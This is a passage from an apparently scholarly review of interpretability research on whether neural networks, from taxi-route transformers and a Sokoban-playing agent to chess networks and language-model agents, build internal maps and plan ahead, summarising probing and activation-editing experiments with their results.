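| Detour rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Pairs that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

The repair works well on ordinary long rides but leaves three quarters of the failures on detours. It strengthens the correct signal without removing the interference, which may explain some of the remaining failures. But other failures have little to do with position. In a larger set of detour rides, the model made an illegal move in 26% and stopped at the wrong place in another 11%. The test also forces the taxi away from its goal until it has barely enough moves left to get there, so a model that learned to wander then has to drive almost straight to its destination. Combining the position repair with the edit that reduces wandering would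 help separate these causes.

Superposition may also explain less than Beckmann and colleagues' account suggests. In 29% of the illegal moves on ordinary long rides, and 49% of those on detour rides, the strongest wrong intersection hardly overlapped with the true one, so crowded directions can't be the main problem there. The position signal had become so weak that almost anything could obscure it. It is unclear why the signal weakens so much, though the destination has some effect. When the researchers changed only the destination from a near one to a far one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases, and they say they don't know what purpose this serves.

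Still, I would not want to call this model's map incoherent, and neither should anyone else who accepts the interventions.

The model represents where streets lead and bases its moves on its represented position. Vafa and colleagues were right that it is unreliable far from its goal, but it could have a good map and still track its position on that map poorly.

### The training routes decide much of it

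This defense doesn't extend to the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly by linear probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
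| Typical error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Harsh detour rides that reach the goal | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The 12.7% and the linear probe's 91% on the shortest-path model were measured differently, so they do not necessarily conflict. Vafa and colleagues counted correct readings over all moments in the test routes, while Beckmann and colleagues counted intersections and used averages instead of a trained probe. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path model, a linear probe was right 92% of the time and the averages only 54%. Yet edits along the probe's directions redirected the taxi less often than edits along the averages (21% against 36%). The model therefore holds more information about its position than the 12.7% suggests, but there is little evidence that it uses this information as the random-walk model does.

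These models do represent direction fairly well. They may rely on direction and familiar sequences of turns, which would be enough to find shortest paths through a city laid out mostly as a grid. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that they produce excellent ordinary routes and fail badly after a few detours.

The variety of the routes seems to matter most. The random-walk data set is also larger than the others, and the shortest-path model is much smaller than the random-walk model. But the noisy-path model did almost as badly as the shortest-path model, even though it has the same design as the random-walk model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and processed more text in training because it went through its routes five times. A shortest path never doubles back, rarely uses side streets and can often be continued from habit. On a random walk, a model can predict which moves are possible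 next only from the taxi's location. The unfed rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze also learned by wandering rather than by following direct routes to a goal.

A random-walk model learns which moves are legal at an intersection before it learns which intersection it is at. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model of this kind through 300,000 training steps. By step 1,500, they could read the complete set of legal moves from its activity for 87% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 9% of the intersections. Its internal compass was also largely in place, yet it completed only 4% of harsh detours. By the end of training, it could tell nearly all intersections apart and completed 77% of these detours. Overtrained rats shift in the opposite direction, from place learning to response learning.

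### Does the map help with a new task?

A map should be useful for more than the task that produced it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested trained networks for this by giving them a few examples of a new task and examining their inductive bias, which is their tendency to generalize in one way rather than another.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labeled games. They repeated this 100 times with different labels. A network that generalizes by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not systematically give the same label to games that reach different boards. They scored both tendencies from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect).

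The transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained network with the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not made the network more inclined to generalize by board. The trained transformer separated different boards better when their legal moves differed (0.63) than when their legal moves were the same (0.46). Another type of network, trained to report the whole board, often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

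The same researchers found something similar in physics. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, but the formulas that best fit its predictions were nonsense and differed for each sample of solar systems. The transformer had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning anything like Newton's law of gravity.

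The Othello result is compatible with the edited boards because a network can have a map without generalizing by it. The network can represent every square, yet a new label may be easiest to learn from whatever is most prominent in its activity, which may be the set of legal moves. Affordance packing in the taxi model suggests how this could happen. If two places have similar directions because they allow the same moves, a new response learned at one will tend to spread to the other. Vafa and colleagues didn't run their test on the taxi models, so this connection is untested.

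But they also found that, with much more data on the new task, the Othello transformer learned to report which color had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained one. So what it had learned about the board did help, but not when it had only 100 examples.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

Ordinary training gives a transformer little reason to keep a compact record of where it is, since it can always look back at the full list of moves. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added such a reason. Alongside the transformer, they trained a small network p to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next move:

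ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ is the transformer's final-layer activity after move t, and xₜ₊₁ is the next move. Training penalizes the difference between the prediction ĥₜ₊₁ and the actual hₜ₊₁. The prediction can succeed only if hₜ already contains what matters about the route so far, which for a taxi is mainly its position and destination. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network predicted both hₜ₊₁ and the next move perfectly, hₜ would contain everything from the past that helps to predict the future.

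Teoh and colleagues trained models on the random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. Next-latent prediction raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71, and with 75% random detours it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because the team tested only destinations within 50 moves. They wanted to avoid penalizing a model for poor long-range planning, but the limit also excludes many of the rides on which the model loses track of the taxi's location.

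A simpler change, training the model to predict several moves ahead, also reached 95% on their detours but didn't improve compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this training improves both compression and resistance to detours in models trained on shortest paths. However, its detour test changed only 1% of moves, and the original shortest-path model didn't collapse until 10% of moves were changed.

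Beckmann and colleagues ran the original, harder tests on Teoh and colleagues' models. Next-latent prediction raised the accuracy of the street probes from 82% to 95% and more than halved the rate at which the model mistook its position, but it raised success on harsh detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The ordinary model, trained for six rounds, already scored well above the much larger original, which scored 63.1% after one round.

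Better knowledge of the streets therefore did little to improve performance on detours, perhaps because the model hardly needs that knowledge to choose a route. It could pick the legal move that points most directly toward the goal and use its knowledge of where streets lead only to keep track of its position. That works well in most of Manhattan, but it fails where one-way streets require a driver to head away from the goal first. Handling those streets well requires considering where a turn leads before making it, and none of these experiments shows a taxi model doing that.

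## Do agents trained without a planner plan ahead?

A map contains information needed for a plan, but an agent still has to work out the plan. A driver who knows every street in Manhattan can choose each turn by heading toward the destination, without planning a route, and the random-walk taxi model may do the same.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that makes this difference testable. An agent plans if it represents possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does now. It may represent the future as actions or as the states those actions produce. An agent can meet this definition without a separate world model or the explicit search that a model-based program runs, but not by following a chain of habits. A rat that turns right,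 sees the next junction and turns left isn't planning, even if its future is predictable, because it hasn't compared that future with another.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The right first push may depend on where another box has to go many moves later.

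In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network updates each set mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbors, using the same rule everywhere. The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. The design has no component for simulating moves or building a search tree, though a memory laid out like the board probably helps with a board puzzle.

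Guez and colleagues tested for behavior they would expect from a planner, such as coping with new situations, rather than looking for plans inside the network. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while a smaller version of the network had a gap of 33.5 points. The agent also lost only 3.5% of its performance when they gave it seven boxes instead of four.

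They also expected a planner to benefit from more time to compute. They made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra ticks of computation but no new information. This improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not improve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newly trained DRC agent. The benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The agent also often paused for a few steps on its own.

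Standing still would not help an agent that follows an open-loop action sequence, but it might help a network that stores a move for each familiar pattern, if the network needs several ticks to recognize the pattern. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to rule this out.

### Reading arrows from the agent's memory

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

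Linear probes could read both from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. Probes given the raw board did far worse, so the network had already done most of the computation. Adding the numbers from the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the probes' accuracy, which means the network stores each direction at the square it applies to.

When Bush and colleagues drew these directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined into a path for the agent and routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes one was missing. The routes formed over the first few ticks and moves. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, an algorithm that works from the start and the goal at the same time until the two paths meet.

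The agent also revised its routes. In one level, the arrows first followed a direct route that would not work, then switched to a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it would push a box to. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, the arrows matched its later behavior more and more closely over the 15 extra ticks. This shows that the agent's decision was settling, but not that it was improving. However, agents of this kind also solve more levels after standing still.

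To test whether the agent used the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels these were routes for the agent to reach the boxes, and in others they were routes for pushing a box to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then edited its memory at chosen squares by adding the probe's direction for an answer such as "never" or "down", much as Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello boards. They added the direction for "never" at squares along the short route and the direction for a single arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those of similar-sized edits that used random directions.

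| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random directions | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest. A reactive agent might also have found it, because the edits kept discouraging it from taking the short route. But in Bush and colleagues' examples, the arrows in the agent's memory changed along with its behavior, as we would expect if it had formed a new plan.

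The arrows and the benefit of extra time also developed together. Bush and colleagues examined snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could decode the arrows in a snapshot, the more additional levels the agent solved when given extra time to think.

### How the network extends and abandons a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 by hand and found that many stand for movement in one direction. For example, a high number in such a channel might mean that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. They classified 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the agent and the boxes. Most of the others mark objects,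 hold only the next move, or have no clear meaning.

Some path channels represent moves in the next ten steps or so, and others represent later ones. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box has to move up through it and another has to move right through it later, the network keeps the second move in a long-term channel until the first is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends on a plan that it keeps from one move to the next.

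They could also change the agent's actions by editing these channels directly. Editing the box channels worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% for edits based on linear probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53% and 21%. They concluded that the probes had partly relied on channels that correlate with the plan but don't control behavior. Other probe studies may have the same problem.

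The weights that connect these channels show how the network builds a path. In a simplified example, a row of squares has a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. At first, the channel for pushing right is active only at squares 1 and 4, next to the target. A set of weights called a plan extension kernel passes activity from each square to the one on its right, because that is where a push to the right would move the box. Another kernel passes activity to the left, from the target back toward the box. After one round, the channel is active at all four squares, which completes the path. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

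If there is a wall on square 3, the network produces negative activity there, and the kernel that works backward passes this activity to square 2 and then to square 1. This cancels the path and lets another route replace it. If two routes from the same box survive, the channels for their first moves suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

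This is a crude kind of evaluation. A model-based learner gives a shorter route a higher value, but the Sokoban network does not seem to record how long a route is. It usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network's behavior still counts as planning, because it represents possible routes, rejects those that run into obstacles, and acts on the one that remains. To do this, it has also learned part of a world model, since its kernels represent where each push would move a box.

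Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starting points, had similar kernels. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC agent that played a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it is rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input, much as a language model does with words.

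To find puzzles that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve, the researchers selected 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's turn separately. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

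To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. They then copied its activity at a single square in one layer into a run on the original position. This is called activation patching. They measured how much it lowered the log odds of the correct first move, where a move with probability p has log odds of

log(p / (1 − p))

Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

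A component in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing only the connection between these two destinations lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the component's 4,095 other connections all at once.

Other components connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. If the third move is a rook move, the rook components could help the network work out what the rook would do from its new square. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that these components carried from that square to others, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe could also identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

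The destination of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. This is odd for a planner, because anticipating replies is a large part of looking ahead in chess. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if the network compares the two. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh.

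### The case for stored patterns

Another possible explanation for these results is that Leela's network stored a good move for each of many patterns, much as an experienced chess player often recognizes a familiar checkmate without calculating it. The network learned to predict the outcomes of searches, so it could have stored those outcomes without learning to search.

In the puzzle above, the pattern might be a vulnerable king, a pawn that has to capture on g6, and a rook that can reach h4. The stored response is to put the knight on g6. Disturbing the network's activity at h4 would destroy part of the pattern, so the network would stop recommending the knight move even if it had never represented the rook's move as a future event. Because this pattern nearly always ends with the rook on h4, a probe could also read that move from activity that represents only the present position.

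In the two-step task, an agent with a latent-state habit makes choices that look like planning. Some of Cruz's results suggest that the network, too, relies on stored patterns. The effects of future moves depended heavily on which moves shared a destination. They were strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, but weak when the player recaptured on the same square. One component mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another mattered more when it did not. Cruz writes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

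This explanation doesn't work well for the Sokoban agent. The plan extension kernels are also stored, but they encode where a push moves a box, not which push succeeded in training. Response learning lacks this knowledge of where a movement leads. Because the same kernels apply to every square, the network can combine them into routes it has never used. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, by strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 so that longer paths would remain stable. This was only one level, and the network needed help, but it could not have found the route by remembering small boards.

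Bush and colleagues also show the agent changing its plans when walls appear or disappear partway through a level. These cases are much like the detour and shortcut tests for rats, except that the researchers could see the plan change. They give only examples and no success rate, so the agent's high success on new levels and levels with extra boxes is stronger evidence of how widely its planning works.

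The chess results are harder to interpret. The components that follow a piece's movements seem general, which they wouldn't need to be if the network only stored a list of patterns. Cruz also found that the component that carries information back from the third move works similarly for the fifth and seventh. The network therefore seems to have some reusable machinery for looking ahead, but it could still rely on familiar patterns to decide when to use it.

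### When the network finds the winning move and plays another

Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats made their habitual turn even though they still knew where the food had been. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found something similar in Leela's network, which they report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. After each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network's final choice was different. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles.

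The earlier layers may have found these moves by luck, since the solutions are mostly checks and captures, which a simple preference for attacking moves would also favor. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

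In 68% of forgotten puzzles, the network had replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues concluded that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead. When they edited the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it has already found the answer. In a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before. The repeated look-ahead experiments are better evidence that the network had represented the winning line. If so, it can look ahead and still choose its move based on a general preference. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what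 the network will do.

### Chess positions unlike those in training

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to copy the moves of Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. They removed every training position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens. They then tested whether the network relied on stored patterns by giving it positions that could not have occurred in training. The table shows how often its move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice.

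| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like those in training | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 68% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and extra rooks | 90% | 2% |

The network found the complete solution to 54.7% of the puzzles with promoted pieces, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. It can't have memorized whole positions, but it could still be using smaller patterns that an extra queen doesn't change. The score for shuffled starting positions is low partly because there are several good opening moves, so the network can play well without matching Stockfish's first choice.

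Full games are a better test of its strategy. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960, which uses shuffled starting positions, and last at Horde, in which one side has 36 pawns and no king. An engine that searches can work out good moves in unfamiliar positions, so this drop suggests that the network's strategy depends more on familiarity, though unfamiliar positions affect its knowledge of the rules much less. Against people and programs on Lichess, however, the network was about as strong at Chess960 as at ordinary chess, perhaps because human opponents also rely on familiar openings and patterns.

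Mészáros and colleagues didn't check whether their network represented future moves internally, so the experiment can't show whether it looked ahead in the puzzles it solved. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports a similar weakness in general-purpose language models, which played decently in positions close to their likely training data but much less reliably elsewhere.

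### A predictable future without a demonstrated plan

The by-product explanation still fits some results that researchers have described as planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a large grid world by finding food and water and avoiding predators. The agents first explored widely, then returned to feeding places they had found. A linear probe of an agent's memory could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a simple baseline.

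But an agent that habitually returns to known feeding places has a fairly predictable future even if it never compares destinations. And the probe beat the baseline only when training included an extra task, reporting the agent's current position. Without this task, agents also did worse in large arenas, so information about their current position was probably useful to them. It is unknown whether they used the information about their future position, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test whether editing it would change where the agents went.

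## Do language-model agents use maps or remembered routes?

Most of the agents described so far learned about their surroundings through long training on one kind of task. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of ordinary text. It becomes an agent when software describes a situation to it in words and carries out the moves it writes. It usually first receives a layout in its prompt, the text it is given for the task. Its connections stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns about the layout must be held in its activations or in written text.

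A language-model agent can keep a map in its activations, as Othello-GPT does. It can also write one out while reasoning, or use an external one, such as a notes file or a program that simulates the environment. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that an external map belongs to the whole system rather than to the model, and that people can inspect it.

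The agent may also need no map because the prompt already gives it a route or its training text described the place. According to van Duijn and colleagues, researchers have read the coordinates of real cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. If a model gives good directions from Paris to Rome, it may have worked them out or remembered them.

Researchers can test an agent on invented places with random names, so that it can't rely on memories from training, and ask for a route that isn't in the prompt, so that it can't copy one. To find out whether the agent uses a particular map, they can edit the map. If the route changes to match the edit, the agent computed it from the map. An unchanged route is harder to interpret, because the agent may have gone back to the original description in its prompt.

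### Tolman's tests as text

In 2023 Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned tests like Tolman's into written questions for eight language models, including GPT-4. In the simplest layout, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50. The model has to say which room it would choose from the lobby. Then the prompt changes something:

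- **Reward:** the chest in room 5 now holds $100.
- **Connections:** room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5.
- **Shortcut:** a new door in the lobby opens into room 7, which leads directly to room 6.
- **Detour:** the usual door to the $50 is blocked, but a new route runs through rooms 7 and 8 to room 6.

The best choice from the lobby changes to room 1 in the first two cases and to room 7 in the others. The researchers used six layouts. One was a longer version of the two corridors in which doors sometimes led to unexpected rooms, and another was a branching tree. Three were tightly connected clusters of rooms with few links between clusters. The researchers also presented the same structures as friendships between people or relations between objects.

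On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 for paths of one step, 0.82 for two and 0.55 for three. It scored 0.55 on detours and 0.56 on shortcuts. In the clustered layouts, the models used connections that did not exist, took needlessly long paths or went around in loops. When the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 at its least random setting never found the shortest path in 30 attempts. Yet the models could correctly list which rooms were connected.

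Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand cognitive maps. In the simple layouts, the prompt already describes each complete route, so a model only has to swap one step. The clustered prompts list single connections, which the model has to chain together. Size alone did not explain the failures, since the models did worse on a tree of 7 rooms than on two corridors with 12 rooms.

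The shortcut question is easier in one respect than Tolman's sunburst maze, because the prompt gives the new door's destination. The question therefore tests a model's ability to combine connections but doesn't test for knowledge of distances and directions.

These scores are from 2023 models and don't show how well current ones perform. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, does well on some related tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had it move through small grids drawn in text. When it had to fetch a key and open a door before reaching the goal, it succeeded in all 100 trials. None of the newer studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they are dated too.

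### A layout that forms in the activations but goes unused

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) made models work out a layout from a list of words. They placed unrelated words on the squares of a hidden grid, generated a random walk across it, and gave the model a list of the words along the walk. The list shows which words are neighbors but not the direction of any step. As the list grew, the model's activations came to reflect the grid, so that words close together on it had similar activations. Park and colleagues had already reported this effect.

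The researchers then tested whether four open-weight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, could use this layout. The models reliably named a valid neighbor when they continued the list directly. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate answer, although their activations reflected the grid just as well.

In a second test, the models had to discover a rule. About ten pairs of words followed the list, each linking a square to the one two rows below it, and the model had to complete a new pair. The models did best on a 4-by-4 grid, where they got about 40% correct. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on that grid, so those models could often discover the rule once they had the layout. The activations for the words in the example pairs also reflected the grid less well than those for the same words in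 the list. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the layouts were largely "inert", meaning that they were present in the activations but unavailable for a new task.

One possible explanation is that the models never had a map. A model might only track which words tend to follow each word. The words for nearby squares have many of the same followers, so their activations would be similar, much as nearby squares have similar entries in the successor representation. A researcher comparing the activations would find the shape of the grid, even though the model had no information about which square is two rows down. Fang and Rajan's small transformer could navigate using a record of someone else's wandering, but the record included every move, and the transformer had trained on many such grids.

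### Links rather than coordinates

Larger models can use relationships stated in the prompt to work out others. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open-weight models two statements about three people or things and asked about a relationship that neither statement mentioned. The statements described family trees, orderings by age and similar structures, not places. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when the names were random three-letter strings and the models couldn't have remembered the answers from training.

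A model could do this in two ways. It could work out where each new person fits as it reads, much as in path integration. Or it could store each stated link separately and chain the links together when someone asks. Qin and colleagues told these apart by splicing activations from two texts:

- Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first text and her sister in the second. The researchers ran the model on the first text but replaced its activations for "has daughter Carol" with those from the second. The model's answer should have changed to "sister" if these activations already encoded Carol's relation to Alice, and stayed "granddaughter" if they encoded only the link between Beth and Carol.

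In most cases the answers fit separate links, but some, especially in family trees, shifted toward the relationship in the other text. Overall, the models seem to have had something like a list of connections, which they searched to produce answers. This is closer to a model-based learner than to an agent with grid-like units.

The list can be inconsistent. In another experiment, the researchers edited a small part of the stored information so that the name Daisy replaced Alice in one kind of lookup. The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree fits both answers. Because the edit changed the model's answer, it is also good evidence that the model used these links.

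Separate links may help explain why the models of 2023 could list the connections between rooms but not find a path through them. Following a long chain of links takes many steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to take them before it produces the next word. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger models and written reasoning both provide more room for such a search. Their questions needed only two links, so the results don't show how long a chain a model can follow without written reasoning.

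### Reading an agent's map as it moves

Arghal and colleagues examined the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids. Each grid had between 7 and 15 squares on a side, and the prompt showed all of it, including the walls, the goal and the agent's position. The researchers generated the grids at random, so the agent couldn't have remembered routes through them. It chose a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always did so on grids without walls, but only 67% of the time in mazes without loops.

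They trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, linear probes were right about only 39% of squares, while small neural-network probes were right about 76%. The probes located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but were much less reliable about walls. The information they recovered was therefore closer to the taxi model's goal compass than to a floor plan, though the agent could still look up the walls in its prompt.

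Other researchers have had mixed success reading layouts from language models. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that linear methods can recover described spatial layouts from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), linear probes accounted for at most 37% of the variation in spatial quantities in Qwen2.5-7B.

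To test whether the decoded map drives the agent's moves, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The agent's moves agreed with them 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded one. The researchers take this to mean that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

This evidence is weak. The true grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did at every grid size. An inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, because the agent has only four possible moves and often two of them lead toward the goal. The fit improved when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more candidates makes more moves count as correct whatever the agent is doing.

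The interventions give more reason for doubt. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the agent's answer. Replacing every layer at the text of the grid is nearly the same as giving the agent a different grid to read. They accept that they have not established a causal link.

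They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using activations from before. It got all of the next five moves right at most 7% of the time, using activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that is too weak a baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. Accuracy at decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%, perhaps because the agent needed only its next move by then.

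One result looks more like habit. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door, the agent picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

The format of the prompt can change how much spatial reasoning a task needs. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested Llama 3 models on an empty 5-by-5 grid. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials when the prompt gave coordinates, but in at most 30% when it drew the grid or described it in prose. With coordinates, a model can pick a good move without a map by comparing two numbers. Martorell found units whose activity tracked the agent's position in every format, but decoders that read the whole grid in one format mostly failed in another.

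### Training a city into the model

A language model can also learn a layout through further training, storing the map in its weights. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city of 100 by 100 kilometers, with a road every kilometer and 1,024 named places. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences that gave the distance and direction between two places. After training on 80% of the pairs, its distance estimates for the remaining pairs were off by 0.11% on average. A nonlinear probe could recover each place's coordinates to within about 1.2 kilometers, though no training sentence had mentioned coordinates.

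They then trained the model on fastest routes between places. For new pairs of places that had appeared in other routes, it gave exactly the right route 84% of the time. It never did so for places that had appeared in no route, but its routes to them ended about 10 kilometers from the goal, compared with 50 for a model that had skipped the training on distances and directions. That training had apparently taught the model where the places were, which was enough to set off in the right direction but not to find the roads.

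Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness when they changed one step in routes that the model normally got right and then let it continue.

| Change | Next road valid | Distance from the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 km |
| Different distance along the road | 59% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |
| Different road | 12% | 27 km |

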